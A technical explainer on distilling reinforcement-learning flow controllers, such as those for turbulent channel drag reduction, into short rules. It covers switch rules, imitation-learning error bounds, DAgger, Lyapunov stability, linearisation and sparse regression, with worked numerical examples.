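Sonoda and colleagues explain part of this physically. Where a vortex pushes slow fluid down, opposition control blows to cancel the downward motion. The ReLU network applies suction there instead, which they think holds the slow streak near the wall and stops it from lifting off later. If so, opposition control would cancel the immediate motion but leave the streak more likely to lift off.

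The feedback loop itself is another reason. Air or water at these speeds barely compresses, so blowing at the wall pushes the fluid at sensor height upwards almost at once. A wall-normal switch then measures a positive v′ and applies full suction, which makes v′ negative and triggers blowing again. In the simulation, this switch and the ReLU network both flipped between blowing and suction at every control update, 0.6 wall units of time apart. That interval is a simulation setting, so the same rule might behave differently with a different interval. The streamwise switch also disturbs its own readings, but it produced a wave that travelled downstream at about 28 times the average flow speed.

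The map's two coloured regions don't show that the blowing at the wall would form waves that span the channel. To test whether the waves themselves were reducing the drag, Sonoda and colleagues averaged the blowing across the channel and replayed the result as a fixed sequence that did not respond to the flow. Drag hardly fell, so the benefit must come from the smaller variations on top of the waves, which respond to the local flow.

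The controller also uses different parts of its map over time. When the ReLU network first takes over, its blowing pattern closely follows the streamwise fluctuations u′. Within 30 wall units of time it has damped them, and the pattern mostly opposes v′. An engineer would therefore infer a streamwise rule from the network's first actions and something close to opposition control from its later ones.

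### Changing the reward changes the rule

The first four networks paid nothing for blowing. Sonoda and colleagues then trained the ReLU network with a penalty on effort, using the reward

r = −C_f − (d/2) × (the average of φ² over the wall),

where C_f is the friction coefficient, a scaled measure of the average wall friction, and d is the price of effort. At the lowest price, the map kept its two regions, but the blowing nearly vanished in the middle, where both fluctuations are small. At the two higher prices, the map came to look like opposition control. Sonoda and colleagues conclude that opposition control can be considered optimal when effort is expensive.

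A simplified calculation shows why a penalty should soften a switch. Suppose that at some reading each unit of blowing brings a benefit b, which may be negative. The controller then has to maximise

bφ − dφ²/2, with φ between −1 and 1.

If d is 0, the best choice is full blowing whenever b is positive and full suction whenever b is negative, however small b is. If d is positive, the best choice is φ = b/d, capped at the limits, which is a proportional rule whose slope falls as d rises. The benefit in a real flow isn't proportional to the blowing, as the failure of the wall-normal switch shows, and the calculation doesn't explain why the penalised networks switched from u′ to v′. But it suggests that the sharp edge is due in large part to the lack of a penalty on blowing.

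The penalty weights were also very high. From the stated Reynolds numbers, C_f in the uncontrolled flow is about 0.008. At the highest weight, d = 0.1, blowing and sucking at full strength everywhere incurs a penalty of 0.05, six times the entire friction. Any d above roughly 0.005 would make a full-strength switch with a 31% drag reduction worse than no control. Unsurprisingly, the penalised networks learned to blow and suck only weakly. In order of increasing penalty weight, they reduced drag by 23%, 7% and 14% in the full channel, so the two that resemble opposition control do less well than opposition control.

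Sonoda and colleagues estimate that the blowing used 0.53% of the power needed to pump the uncontrolled flow when effort was not penalized, and 0.14% under the highest penalty. That penalty therefore saved about 0.4% of the pumping power but lost 17 percentage points of drag reduction, so the switch is much better on energy alone. A high penalty could still make sense for hardware that wastes most of its power or wears out when it reverses quickly, but then the designer should base the penalty on the hardware.

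How closely a policy resembles a simple rule can depend even on the form of the reward. Sonoda and colleagues trained a ReLU network with a reward of 1/C_f instead of −C_f, although both rank levels of friction in the same order. The network's map moved closer to a pure streamwise rule, while its drag reduction in training was similar or slightly larger.

The drag reduction also depends on the limit on the blowing. Zhou and colleagues trained their network to reduce turbulent energy, using only streamwise readings. At a friction Reynolds number of about 180, it reduced drag by 24.9% with blowing limited to one friction velocity, barely more than opposition control's 24.0%. Raising the limit to two and three friction velocities gave 34.6% and 35.6%, though the gains were smaller at higher Reynolds numbers. The 24.9% is surprisingly low compared with the 37% that Sonoda and colleagues got from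 a streamwise switch under the same limit. Zhou and colleagues controlled only one wall and used a somewhat higher Reynolds number, so the switch may work less well in those conditions. Or their training may have missed a better and much simpler rule. Testing the switch in their channel would show which explanation is right.

### A second set of networks

In *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*, Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same two readings at the same height. Their channel has one solid wall and a frictionless upper boundary, at a friction Reynolds number of 180. In the minimal channel, one of their best networks reduced drag by 43%, against 26% for opposition control. In a larger channel, the same network reduced drag by 30% without further training, against 20% for opposition control. They suggest that part of the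 drop arises because the minimal channel has room for only one slow streak, so the network's training did not include interactions between neighbouring streaks.

The network's lead over opposition control in the larger channel may be smaller than ten percentage points. Guastoni and colleagues also cite a reduction of about 24% by opposition control in a channel of the same size, and say their own tests are consistent with it. Against that figure, the network's lead would be six points.

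Training was less reliable than these figures suggest. Guastoni and colleagues made three training runs from each of six starting flows, and some never produced a controller that reduced drag. They left these failed runs out of the average learning curves. The trained controller they tested did about equally well from all six starting flows. Sonoda and colleagues also had a failure when they gave the network a second hidden layer of eight nodes, and they are unsure why.

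The successful networks resemble each other. *Drag-reduction strategies in wall-bounded turbulent flows using deep reinforcement learning*, by the same group as Guastoni's study, includes maps of networks trained with sensors at 10 and at 15 wall units. Both respond mostly to u′ and little to v′, applying suction under slow fluid and blowing under fast fluid. The network with sensors at 10 wall units reduced drag by 35% in the minimal channel and 28.8% in the larger one.

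The readings also changed under control much as they did in the earlier study. Guastoni and colleagues found that their network greatly narrowed the range of u′ and widened that of v′, and that a wave travelling along the channel weakened the streak. Opposition control reduced the fluctuations but left sweeps and ejections dominant.

This is good evidence that the streamwise pattern isn't an accident of one simulation. The two studies are not fully independent, since both groups used the same learning algorithm, the same limit on the blowing and the same interval between actions, and Guastoni and colleagues thank Hasegawa, who co-wrote the earlier study, for discussions of the set-up. Guastoni's group also made the map but didn't test a one-line rule in their channel, so it remains open whether the streamwise switch would match their network's 30%.

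### Which rule is "the" rule?

Sonoda and colleagues trained their four networks with the same readings, reward and flow, but the networks' boundaries came out at different angles. The tests with leaning switches show how this can happen. If every ε above 0.25 gives nearly the same drag reduction, the reward hardly favors one angle over another, and details such as the shape of σ can determine which angle training produces. So it would be a mistake to look for the physics of turbulence in the ReLU network's particular angle.

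The features that recur deserve more trust. Every successful network without a penalty on effort blows under fast, descending fluid and sucks under slow, rising fluid, and its action depends strongly on u′. The sharp change also recurs, and tests of the rules confirm that it helps when the action depends on u′. Distillation recovered a family of rules that perform similarly in one flow, and the streamwise switch is the simplest of them.

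However, these rules are not interchangeable. For the last reading in the table of examples, the streamwise switch sucks at full strength while the leaning switch blows at full strength. Such disagreements have little effect on the drag in this channel, but they could have a large effect in a flow where those readings are more common or where the wall responds more slowly. An engineer cannot tell from the rules' equal scores at a friction Reynolds number of 150 which one would still work in such a flow.

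Until someone runs that comparison, the choice depends on the hardware. The streamwise switch needs one reading, while the leaning switch needs two. It uses only the sign of that reading, so a sensor that reads 20% too high does no harm. A small constant error is more of a problem, because it can turn full suction into full blowing when u′ is close to zero.

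## Why can a rule that matches the network closely still fail in control?

Sonoda and colleagues chose their rules by running them on the flow. Engineers more often fit a rule to the network's recorded actions, and a rule that matches those actions closely can still fail completely in control. For example, in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) distilled Octo-Base, a general-purpose network for controlling robot arms, from 12 layers to 8. On held-out recordings, the copy predicted the gripper's action with 99.6% of the original's accuracy and did equally well on the direction of movement. When each network controlled a simulated arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 runs and the copy in none.

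The copy lost some abilities more than others. In 24 runs that Jia logged in detail, it moved the aubergine in 18 and grasped it in 11, but never got it to the basket. The original did each of the first two in 20. The copy was still a large network, with 86% of the original's parameters, so an overly simple form can't be the whole explanation. Both networks had the same arm and sensors.

### How small mistakes add up

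Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step incurs a penalty between 0 (no problem) and 1 (failure). Let ε be the probability that the rule chooses a different action from the network, averaged over the states the network visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the rule's total penalty can exceed the network's by up to T²ε.

The rule and the network pass through the same states until they first disagree. If the rule disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of the states the network visits, the chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most Tε. After a disagreement, the rule may be in a state the network never visited, where ε doesn't limit its errors. In the worst case it fails at every remaining step, of which there are at most T, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T.

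If the rule disagrees with the network 1% of the time (ε = 0.01) over T = 100 steps, the bound allows failure at all 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. To lower the bound to a single failed step, the rule would have to agree with the network 99.99% of the time.

How close the rule comes to this worst case depends on how quickly the plant recovers from a wrong action. Suppose the rule has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step of a 100-step run. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, the rule fails in 37 steps on average, compared with one if the plant recovers by the next step.

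*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this problem in two video games. In a kart race, a linear steering rule was fitted to a human driver's laps, using the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image as its input. Extra laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, rules were fitted to the actions of a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. These rules often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from the planner's data.

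### Letting the network correct the rule

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to distillation, it works like this:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a rule to them.
2. Run the rule and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the network's action in each of those states and add the results to the data.
4. Fit a new rule to all the data so far and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the rule that does best in validation.

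The guarantee now uses an ε measured on the states that the rule visits. Let u be the most that one different action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. Over a run of T steps, the extra cost is then at most uTε. The proof starts with a run controlled by the rule and hands the last step to the network, then the last two steps, and so on until the network controls the whole run. Each of the T handovers changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance of disagreement at that step.

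With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the bound is 1 instead of 100. DAgger's bound adds a constant that doesn't grow with T. Its guarantee assumes that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT and that each round supplies unlimited data. It also assumes that the fitting error is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and never smaller than the chance of disagreement. Ross and colleagues also prove a version for limited data, which needs more rounds.

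The bound can be large if either u or ε is large. If the network can't recover from the rule's mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at 100. In the scalar example from the first section, the network loses control above x = 7.5, so its actions at x = 8 are not worth copying. In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the error of the best available rule on all the states collected. A short equation might disagree with the network in 1% of the network's own states but in 10% of this wider set, because it isn't flexible enough to fit them all, and the bound would then be 10u.

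DAgger worked well in both games. With the linear rule, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and never fell off after 15. A neural network is a much more convenient teacher than a human driver because it can easily label a million states.

*Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) describes distilling a power converter's controller, which plans several steps ahead, into a small network that picks one of four switching modes. Randomising the operating conditions broadens the training data but doesn't guarantee that it includes the states the small network reaches when it is in control. The method therefore adds a DAgger step.

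Jia repaired the robot copy differently, by replacing half of its training data with successful runs of the original network in the test environment. The copy then succeeded in 18 of 36 held-out runs, against 17 for the original. Another 10,000 training steps on the old data alone left it at zero successes. None of the new data came from the copy's own mistakes, so in this case successful runs of the original in the test environment were enough to repair it. The failing copy had commanded too little upward movement, but adding a constant upward correction never made it succeed.

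### When actions are continuous

Counting how often the rule and the network disagree makes sense for discrete actions, such as button presses in a game, but not for continuous ones, such as blowing velocities. In the scalar example, −1.2x and −1.5 tanh(0.8x) differ at every x except 0, so ε is 1 and neither bound is useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this is typical, because a function fitted to enough data can get arbitrarily close to a smooth controller and still almost never match it exactly. Foster and colleagues removed the penalty for long tasks by changing the loss, but *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that their result doesn't carry over to continuous control for the same reason.

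If the error is instead measured by its size, the extra cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of plants that settle down both without control and under the expert. For any method that fits a smooth, deterministic rule to the expert's runs, the family includes a plant on which the extra cost is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the achievable fitting error, up to a cap. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the plants may be unstable without control and have enough state variables, the factor becomes 2^T for any form of rule.

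In simulations on one of the difficult stable plants, the copy's control cost rose during training while its error on held-out data fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the plant settles by itself and random actions don't compound their own errors.

A short equation is usually smooth and deterministic, so the first theorem covers it. The theorem doesn't cover a switch or a decision tree, which jumps between actions, but that doesn't make either one safe. The results are also worst cases, and the theorem assumes that the learner has only recorded runs and doesn't know the plant. An engineer distilling a network usually has a simulator and can compute the network's action in any state. In less contrived settings, plain imitation often works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions tasks that policies were able to learn from recorded human demonstrations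 but that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison couldn't solve.

Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, found this exponential growth in a model of a plasma, the hot charged gas in a fusion reactor. Their expert controller applies a field that exactly cancels the plasma's own electric field. The expert's runs start with a ripple of one wavelength. A ripple of half that wavelength would also be unstable, but it never appears in them. Xia and colleagues consider a copy that cancels only the longer ripple and adds a tiny constant push in the shape of the shorter one. On the expert's runs, the copy's error is as small as that push. When the copy controls the plasma, the push starts the shorter ripple, which the copy has no term to oppose, and the ripple grows like e^(0.257t). Making the push 1,000 times smaller delays the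 blow-up by only about 27 units of time.

Distilling a network into a short rule could easily produce a copy like this one, because simplification first drops terms that never matter in the data. Xia and colleagues prove that the deviation grows much more slowly, polynomially with time, if the copy's error is small on its own runs. In their simulations, a DAgger-style method kept the plasma stable for longer than fitting to the expert's runs did.

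### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

The plasma copy made a small error on the data. Two rules can also fit the data equally well, with no error at all, and still be different rules. Suppose that the scalar plant has two sensors, the first reading x and the second always reading 2x. Then −1.2 times the first reading and −0.6 times the second give exactly the same action. So does any rule of the form

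u = −a(first reading) − b(second reading), with a + 2b = 1.2.

More data from the same plant cannot distinguish these rules, because their outputs differ only when the sensors stop agreeing. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the rule that uses only the first sensor works as before, while the rule that uses only the second does nothing, so x grows by a fifth at every step. Fitting methods that favor small weights would give a = 0.24 and b = 0.48. That rule still works if either sensor fails, although without the second one it shrinks x by only 4% per step.

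A good controller makes the problem worse by holding the plant still. Starting from 0.5, the scalar network brings x almost to 0 in two steps, and everything it does afterwards looks the same. Simchowitz and colleagues build their proof on a plant with two state variables, p and q, where p is always 0 in the informative part of the expert's data. Two different plants produce exactly the same data there. With their free parameter set to 0.4, and provided that the rule copies the expert's response to q, a stray value of p evolves as

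p(t+1) = (1.4 + a)p(t) in one plant and p(t+1) = (−0.9 + a)p(t) in the other,

where a is the rule's response to p. The first plant needs an a between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second needs one between −0.1 and 1.9. No single value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes p grow by 15% per step in either plant, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

More varied data solve this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert stabilises the plant and its states are spread widely enough, ordinary fitting avoids the exponential growth. Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for linear plants: when the recorded states vary in every direction, a small enough fitting error guarantees stability over any length of time. An engineer can often create this variety by adding random disturbances to the network's actions while recording. These disturbances don't help with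 the two sensors, though, because the second reads 2x for every value of x.

An engineer can feed the network made-up readings, such as 1 from the first sensor and 0 from the second, and see how it responds. This identifies the rule that copies the network. But if the network was never trained on such readings, its response may be an accident of its starting weights, and a rule that copies the network faithfully would reproduce that response.

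### Stability and the region of attraction

A rule can also match the network closely everywhere and still fail from some starting points. The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the closed loop returns to its target. For the scalar network, this region runs from −7.5 to 7.5.

Engineers can establish such a region without simulating every starting point by finding a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. V is like height in a valley. If every step leads downhill, the state can't climb out and ends up at the bottom. For the scalar plant, V(x) = x² is enough.

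Now take a copy whose largest push is slightly weaker,

u = −1.4 tanh(6x/7).

For x between −0.5 and 0.5, its action is within 0.005 of the network's, and the difference is below 0.1 at every x.

| x now | V now | V next with the network | V next with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.0 | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| 7.2 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 52.4 |
| 8 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

The copy's region of attraction ends at 7, so it fails from every starting point between 7 and 7.5, where the network would succeed. From 7.2, for example, the network slowly recovers while the copy slowly loses control. The average error over ordinary runs shows almost none of this difference, because those runs rarely come near the edge of the region.

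With several state variables, the usual first choice is V = xᵀPx, where x is now a list of numbers and P is a matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. For a linear loop that changes continuously as dx/dt = Mx, Xia and colleagues state that MᵀP + PM must be negative definite, so that V falls from every state except the target. Nonlinear loops rarely have such a convenient test, and a good V can be hard to find.

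Imitation doesn't seem to produce stability by default. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports perturbation tests on robot policies in three collections of simulated tasks. The policies had learned from successful demonstrations, with few examples of what to do after a disturbance. At one setting, only 3 to 88 of the sampled moments per task were confidently stable in closed loop, and hundreds were not.

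### A flow that changes once control begins

Turbulence doesn't settle at a target state while it remains turbulent, so the simple Lyapunov argument doesn't apply and engineers have to run the controller to see whether it works. In *Prediction and control of turbulent channel flow with deep learning*, Park and Choi (2018) trained networks to imitate opposition control by predicting the wall-normal velocity 10 wall units above the wall from pressure and shear stress sensed at the wall. All the training data came from uncontrolled flow. The best predictor was a convolutional network trained against a second network, which learned to distinguish its predictions from real flow fields.

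Once such a network controls the flow, it weakens the turbulence it was trained on. Park and Choi therefore rescaled the predictions for the controlled flow and obtained what they describe as a significant reduction in skin friction.

If, for example, control halved the wall readings but reduced the velocity above by only a quarter, a network that responds in proportion would blow a third too weakly, and multiplying its output by 1.5 would correct this. A single factor can't correct a change in the pattern, such as a different spacing between vortices or a new relation between pressure and shear. The changes can even go in opposite directions, as they did for the two velocity fluctuations under Guastoni and colleagues' network. Lee and colleagues dealt with the same problem in 1997 by continuing to train their network while it was in control.

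### Tests for a distilled rule

A rule meant to replace a network should pass five tests. The first two also apply to a rule meant only to describe the network.

1. *Fidelity on the network's states.* Run the network in the environment where the rule will work, and compare their actions on whole runs left out of the fitting. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so holding out random steps makes the match look too good. Report the largest errors and the errors during rare, strong events as well as the average. In opposition control, 5% of the wall was enough to produce over half of the benefit.

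2. *Fidelity on the rule's own states.* Run the rule and compute what the network would have done at each step. If the two disagree much more here than in the first test, the rule is drifting into states it wasn't fitted on. A replacement may still be acceptable if it performs well there, as −1.2x does at x = 8, but a description isn't.

3. *Closed-loop performance.* Run the rule from many starting points, including some near the edge of what the network can handle, and for as long as the real task lasts. A few dozen runs were enough to expose Jia's copy, which always failed. They can't rule out occasional failures, since a rule that fails in 12% of runs still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 24 times in a row. It takes about 300 successes without a failure to be similarly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. It also helps to repeat some runs in a different simulator. Jagtap warns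 that reinforcement learning can exploit numerical errors in the simulator it trains on, and a faithful copy would inherit the trick.

4. *Repeated training runs.* Train the network and distil it several times from different random starting weights, and count the failures. Features that appear every time are more likely to matter than those that appear once. The choice of when to stop training also needs closed-loop runs, because in Simchowitz and colleagues' experiment the lowest fitting error didn't give the best controller.

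5. *Interventions on the sensors.* Mask or disturb one sensor at a time while the rule is in control, and do the same with the network. If masking a sensor that the rule ignores makes the network much worse, the network was using information that the rule lacks. If the rule performs just as well without it, that information may not have been needed.

The final test must be run in closed loop. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) describes robot policies whose actions only partly followed a false position reading in open loop, which made them look protected against sensor errors. With a lasting 10 mm error in closed loop, none kept that protection. Among one type of policy, the one that looked most robust in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop. Policies that reacted less to false readings also generally succeeded less often, even when the readings were perfect.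 A likely reason is that these policies react weakly to all position readings, including correct ones.

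## How is a network fitted with a short equation?

An engineer can get a short equation from a trained network by taking its slope at one operating point, by fitting a sum of chosen terms to its actions, or by having a computer search through whole formulas. An equation from any of these methods can match the network closely on the states used for the fit but be badly wrong on states slightly outside that range.

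### The slope at one operating point

Linearisation replaces the network near a chosen state x₀ with

u ≈ π(x₀) + K(x − x₀),

where π(x₀) is the network's action at x₀ and K lists its derivatives, one for each reading. Software computes K exactly by back-propagation, the procedure that also supplies the derivatives for training. Suppose that the plant rests at x₀ and nearly follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) around it, with x and u measured from their resting values. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t), and small disturbances die out if every eigenvalue of A + BK is smaller than 1 in size. For the scalar network at x = 0, K is −1.2 and A + BK is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

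The choice of x₀ matters a lot. At x = 3 the scalar network has almost levelled off, with a slope of only −0.04, so an engineer who linearised there would conclude that the controller hardly reacts to x.

Déda, Wolf and Dawson (2024), in *Neural networks in feedback for flow analysis and control*, linearised networks in four simulated systems, including the flow past a confined cylinder. These networks were learned models of the plant, and a second network was the controller, but back-propagation works the same way on both. Déda and colleagues used the slopes to find the plant's resting state. They started from a guess, computed the slopes there, solved for the state at which that linear model would stand still, and repeated the calculation from the new state. An unstable flow soon leaves its resting state, so ordinary recordings contain little data near it. Déda and colleagues collected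 more by alternating random actuation with closed-loop control, which made the model more accurate near the resting state.

Estimating a network's slope takes better data than estimating its action. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x) to the scalar network changes its action by at most 0.01, but changes its slope at zero from −1.2 to −0.2. The resulting rule, u = −0.2x, only just cancels the plant's growth, so x stays where it is. Fitting a line to actions sampled around x₀ averages out such wiggles, but requires choosing how far around x₀ to sample.

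### Networks made of straight pieces

Linearisation can be exact for a network of ReLU units, where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take

u = −relu(x) + relu(−x) − 2relu(x − 1).

- Below 0, only the second unit is active, so u = −x.
- Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, and again u = −x.
- Above 1, the first and third are active, so u = −x − 2(x − 1) = −3x + 2.

The bends of the first two units cancel at x = 0, leaving two straight pieces that meet at x = 1. The action and its derivative at any point inside a piece determine the whole piece exactly.

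A rule taken from the wrong piece of the network can fail badly. On the scalar plant, the full network moves x from 3 to −3.4, then −0.68, then −0.14. An engineer who linearised at x = 2 and used u = −3x + 2 everywhere would instead get −3.4, then 8.12, then −12.6, with each swing larger than the last. The other piece, u = −x, stabilises the plant from every starting point.

The list of pieces grows quickly as units are added. A single layer of n ReLU units with two readings can divide the plane into up to 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, each with its own linear rule. For the eight-node ReLU network that Sonoda and colleagues trained, the limit is 37 regions before the outer tanh. With 64 units and five readings, it is over 8 million. Many of these regions may be tiny or out of the plant's reach, so an engineer can run the network, record which pieces it uses and write down only those, though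 the shorter list won't describe how the network behaves in the other regions.

### Fitting a sum of chosen terms

*Sparse regression* fits one equation to many states at once. The engineer chooses a library of candidate terms θ₁(x), θ₂(x), … and looks for coefficients ξ₁, ξ₂, … that minimise

Σᵢ [uᵢ − Σⱼ ξⱼθⱼ(xᵢ)]² + λR(ξ),

where uᵢ is the network's action in sampled state xᵢ. The first part is the fitting error. In the second, R grows with the size or number of the coefficients, and λ is the price of a longer equation.

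Ideally R would count the nonzero coefficients, but finding the best subset of 55 terms could mean comparing 2⁵⁵ of them, about 36 million billion. A common substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. To see why it removes terms, suppose that one coefficient would be c₀ without a penalty, with c₀ positive, and minimise

(c − c₀)² + λ|c|.

The answer is c = c₀ − λ/2, or exactly 0 if c₀ is less than λ/2. A penalty of λc² would give c₀/(1 + λ), which is smaller than c₀ but never zero.

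Sequential thresholding is another way to remove terms:

1. Choose the library and sample states.
2. Compute the network's action in each state.
3. Fit all the coefficients by least squares.
4. Delete every term whose coefficient is smaller than a threshold.
5. Refit the remaining terms, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until no more disappear.

The threshold makes sense only if the readings have comparable scales. Fitting the scalar network with x and x³ over the range −5 to 5 gives

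u = −0.721x + 0.0196x³.

A threshold of 0.05 would delete the cubic term, even though that term contributes 2.45 at x = 5, more than the network's largest action. If the engineer first divides x by 5, the coefficients become −3.60 and 2.45, and the threshold keeps both terms.

Library terms can also duplicate each other. Controllers for a pendulum often receive the cosine c and sine s of its angle, and since c² + s² = 1, the terms c²s and s³ always add up to s. Two equations that look different can therefore give the same action in every possible state, so a single coefficient may mean little by itself.

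The library also grows quickly with the number of readings. A cubic polynomial in n readings has (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 terms, including the constant. That gives 56 terms for five readings and 22,100 for the 49 readings that Zhou and colleagues' network uses for each action, which is more than the number of weights in the network. An engineer would have to reduce the number of readings first. Déda and colleagues did this for their plant models by multiplying each sensor's reading by a trainable weight, placing an L1 penalty on those weights and setting the small ones to zero. They also penalised the weights deeper in the network, because training could otherwise shrink the sensor weights and enlarge the later ones to compensate. The selected sensors can differ between training runs.

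### SINDy-RL

The best-known form of sparse regression in this field is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), developed to find a system's equations of motion from data. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) used it to model the plant, to model the reward where it couldn't be calculated from the sensor readings, and to distil the finished policy. The networks trained mostly inside the learned plant model, and in one task they needed about a hundredth as many steps in the full simulation as ordinary reinforcement learning.

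That task was to push a cart along a rail so that a pole hanging from it swings up and stays balanced. The controller receives the cart's position and speed, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's rate of rotation. Zolman and colleagues ran the trained network in the learned plant model, added small random displacements to the states it visited, and computed the network's action in each. They then fitted 20 cubic polynomials to resampled versions of these data and averaged the coefficients.

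The resulting equation has at most 55 coefficients, while the network has 4,674 parameters. Over 15 runs in the full simulation, the equation's median reward was about 1% higher than the network's. All the runs started from nearly the same position, so they don't show how well either controller works from unusual starts.

When Zolman and colleagues trained the swing-up network for too long, it became unstable near the balance point. A polynomial fitted to this network balanced the pole steadily and had a median reward about 20% higher than the network's, although both controllers did much worse than the earlier pair. A cubic is too smooth to reproduce sharp quirks in a network, which improves control when those quirks are mistakes.

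Fitting a cubic reduces performance when the network relies on sharp changes in its output. In another task, the controller rotates a cylinder to reduce its drag in a flow, using only the lift force and that force's rate of change. The network reduced drag by 8.7% and the cubic by 3.7%. The network had learned to switch between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, but the cubic applied weak torque over too wide a range between them.

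A one-dimensional calculation shows the difficulty. Over inputs from −1 to 1, the best cubic fit to a switch between −1 and 1 is

2.81x − 2.19x³.

At x = 0.1, the fitted equation gives 0.28 where the switch gives 1, and it doesn't reach 1 until x is about 0.41. If the library included a sign function, one term would fit the switch perfectly. For the cylinder, an engineer could fit a polynomial to the boundary between the two actions and use only the polynomial's sign to choose between them.

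### Why the equations weren't sparse

Zolman and colleagues encouraged sparsity in their fits, but report that the policies "did not end up being sparse". The same method produced much shorter equations elsewhere in their work. For a simulated three-segment swimmer, it reduced the reward to three terms, dominated by the forward speed of the front segment.

Zolman and colleagues expect equations of motion to have few terms because the underlying physics is often simple. There is no similar reason to expect this of a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Their way of choosing the fit may also have made the equation longer. They picked the penalty strength that gave the lowest validation error, which favours a shorter equation only if the extra terms overfit. Someone who wants to read the equation might prefer 10 terms with a slightly larger error.

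### A pendulum and a bachelor's thesis

In their bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Towards Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, Bakker and Mohammad (2025) wanted an equation small enough for the electronics of a flapping-wing drone that weighs about 30 grams. Reinforcement learning failed in their simulation of the drone, so they never got a controller for it, and their main results are for a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and stay upright. The pendulum's score adds up penalties for angle, speed and effort, and 0 would be perfect.

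They fitted two kinds of library, one containing ordinary polynomial terms and the other containing only expressions of the form (A + B)C + D, which the intended chip can compute in one step. They also rounded the coefficients to sums or differences of one or two powers of two, so that the chip could replace multiplication with simpler operations.

| Task and library | Terms in the equation | Network's result | Equation's result |
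|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, cubic | at most 55 | reference | median reward about 1% apart |
| Swimmer, cubic | at most 165 for each of two torques | reference | slight difference in median reward |
| Cylinder, cubic | at most 10 | 8.7% less drag | 3.7% less drag |
| Pendulum, polynomial | 13 | −169 | −212 |
| Pendulum, polynomial | 56 | −169 | −182 |
| Pendulum, chip-friendly | 7 | −169 | −1,072 |
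| Pendulum, chip-friendly | 109 | −169 | −1,118 |

The pendulum scores are averages over only 10 runs, with standard deviations of 109 for the network and over 130 for the two polynomials. The polynomials may therefore be as good as the network or noticeably worse. The chip-friendly equations clearly failed. The one with 109 terms did no better than the one with 7, so a long equation can still lack necessary terms.

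Fidelity to the network predicted these scores poorly. After rounding, the 109-term equation had the smallest error against the network's actions (a mean squared error of 0.20) and the worst score. The 56-term polynomial had the largest error (0.69) and the best score of the four equations. This fits the earlier examples of close copies that fail in control, but I would not rely on it heavily. The thesis's appendix prints the same 13-term equation for every version, including those with 56 and 109 terms, so at least some of its records are mixed up.

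### Extrapolation

Outside the sampled states, the chosen terms determine what the equation does, and polynomials are a particularly bad choice because their highest power eventually dominates. The scalar network shows how quickly this can happen. The standard series for tanh near zero gives the cubic

u = −1.2x + 0.256x³,

which is the linear rule −1.2x with a correction for the network's bend. The table compares it with the cubic fitted between −5 and 5.

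| x | Network | Cubic from the series at 0 | Cubic fitted from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.36 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.70 |
| 3 | −1.48 | +3.31 | −1.63 |
| 5 | −1.50 | +26.0 | −1.16 |
| 7 | −1.50 | +79.4 | +1.67 |

The first cubic is excellent near zero, but at x = 3 it pushes the wrong way. Its closed loop is simple enough to solve:

x(t+1) = 1.2x − 1.2x + 0.256x³ = 0.256x³.

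This shrinks x only if 0.256x² is below 1, so the rule no longer brings x back toward zero once |x| exceeds 1.98. Adding the cubic term to the linear rule made it match the network more closely near zero but, if nothing limits the push, reduced its region of attraction from the whole line to a short interval.

Sampling more widely helps, but it only moves the problem outwards. The fitted cubic works up to 5.16, just beyond the edge of its data, and pushes the wrong way beyond about 6.1. It also fits worse near zero, where it removes only about half of x at each step. Capping the output at 1.5 limits the size of the actions, but a push in the wrong direction still drives x away from zero.

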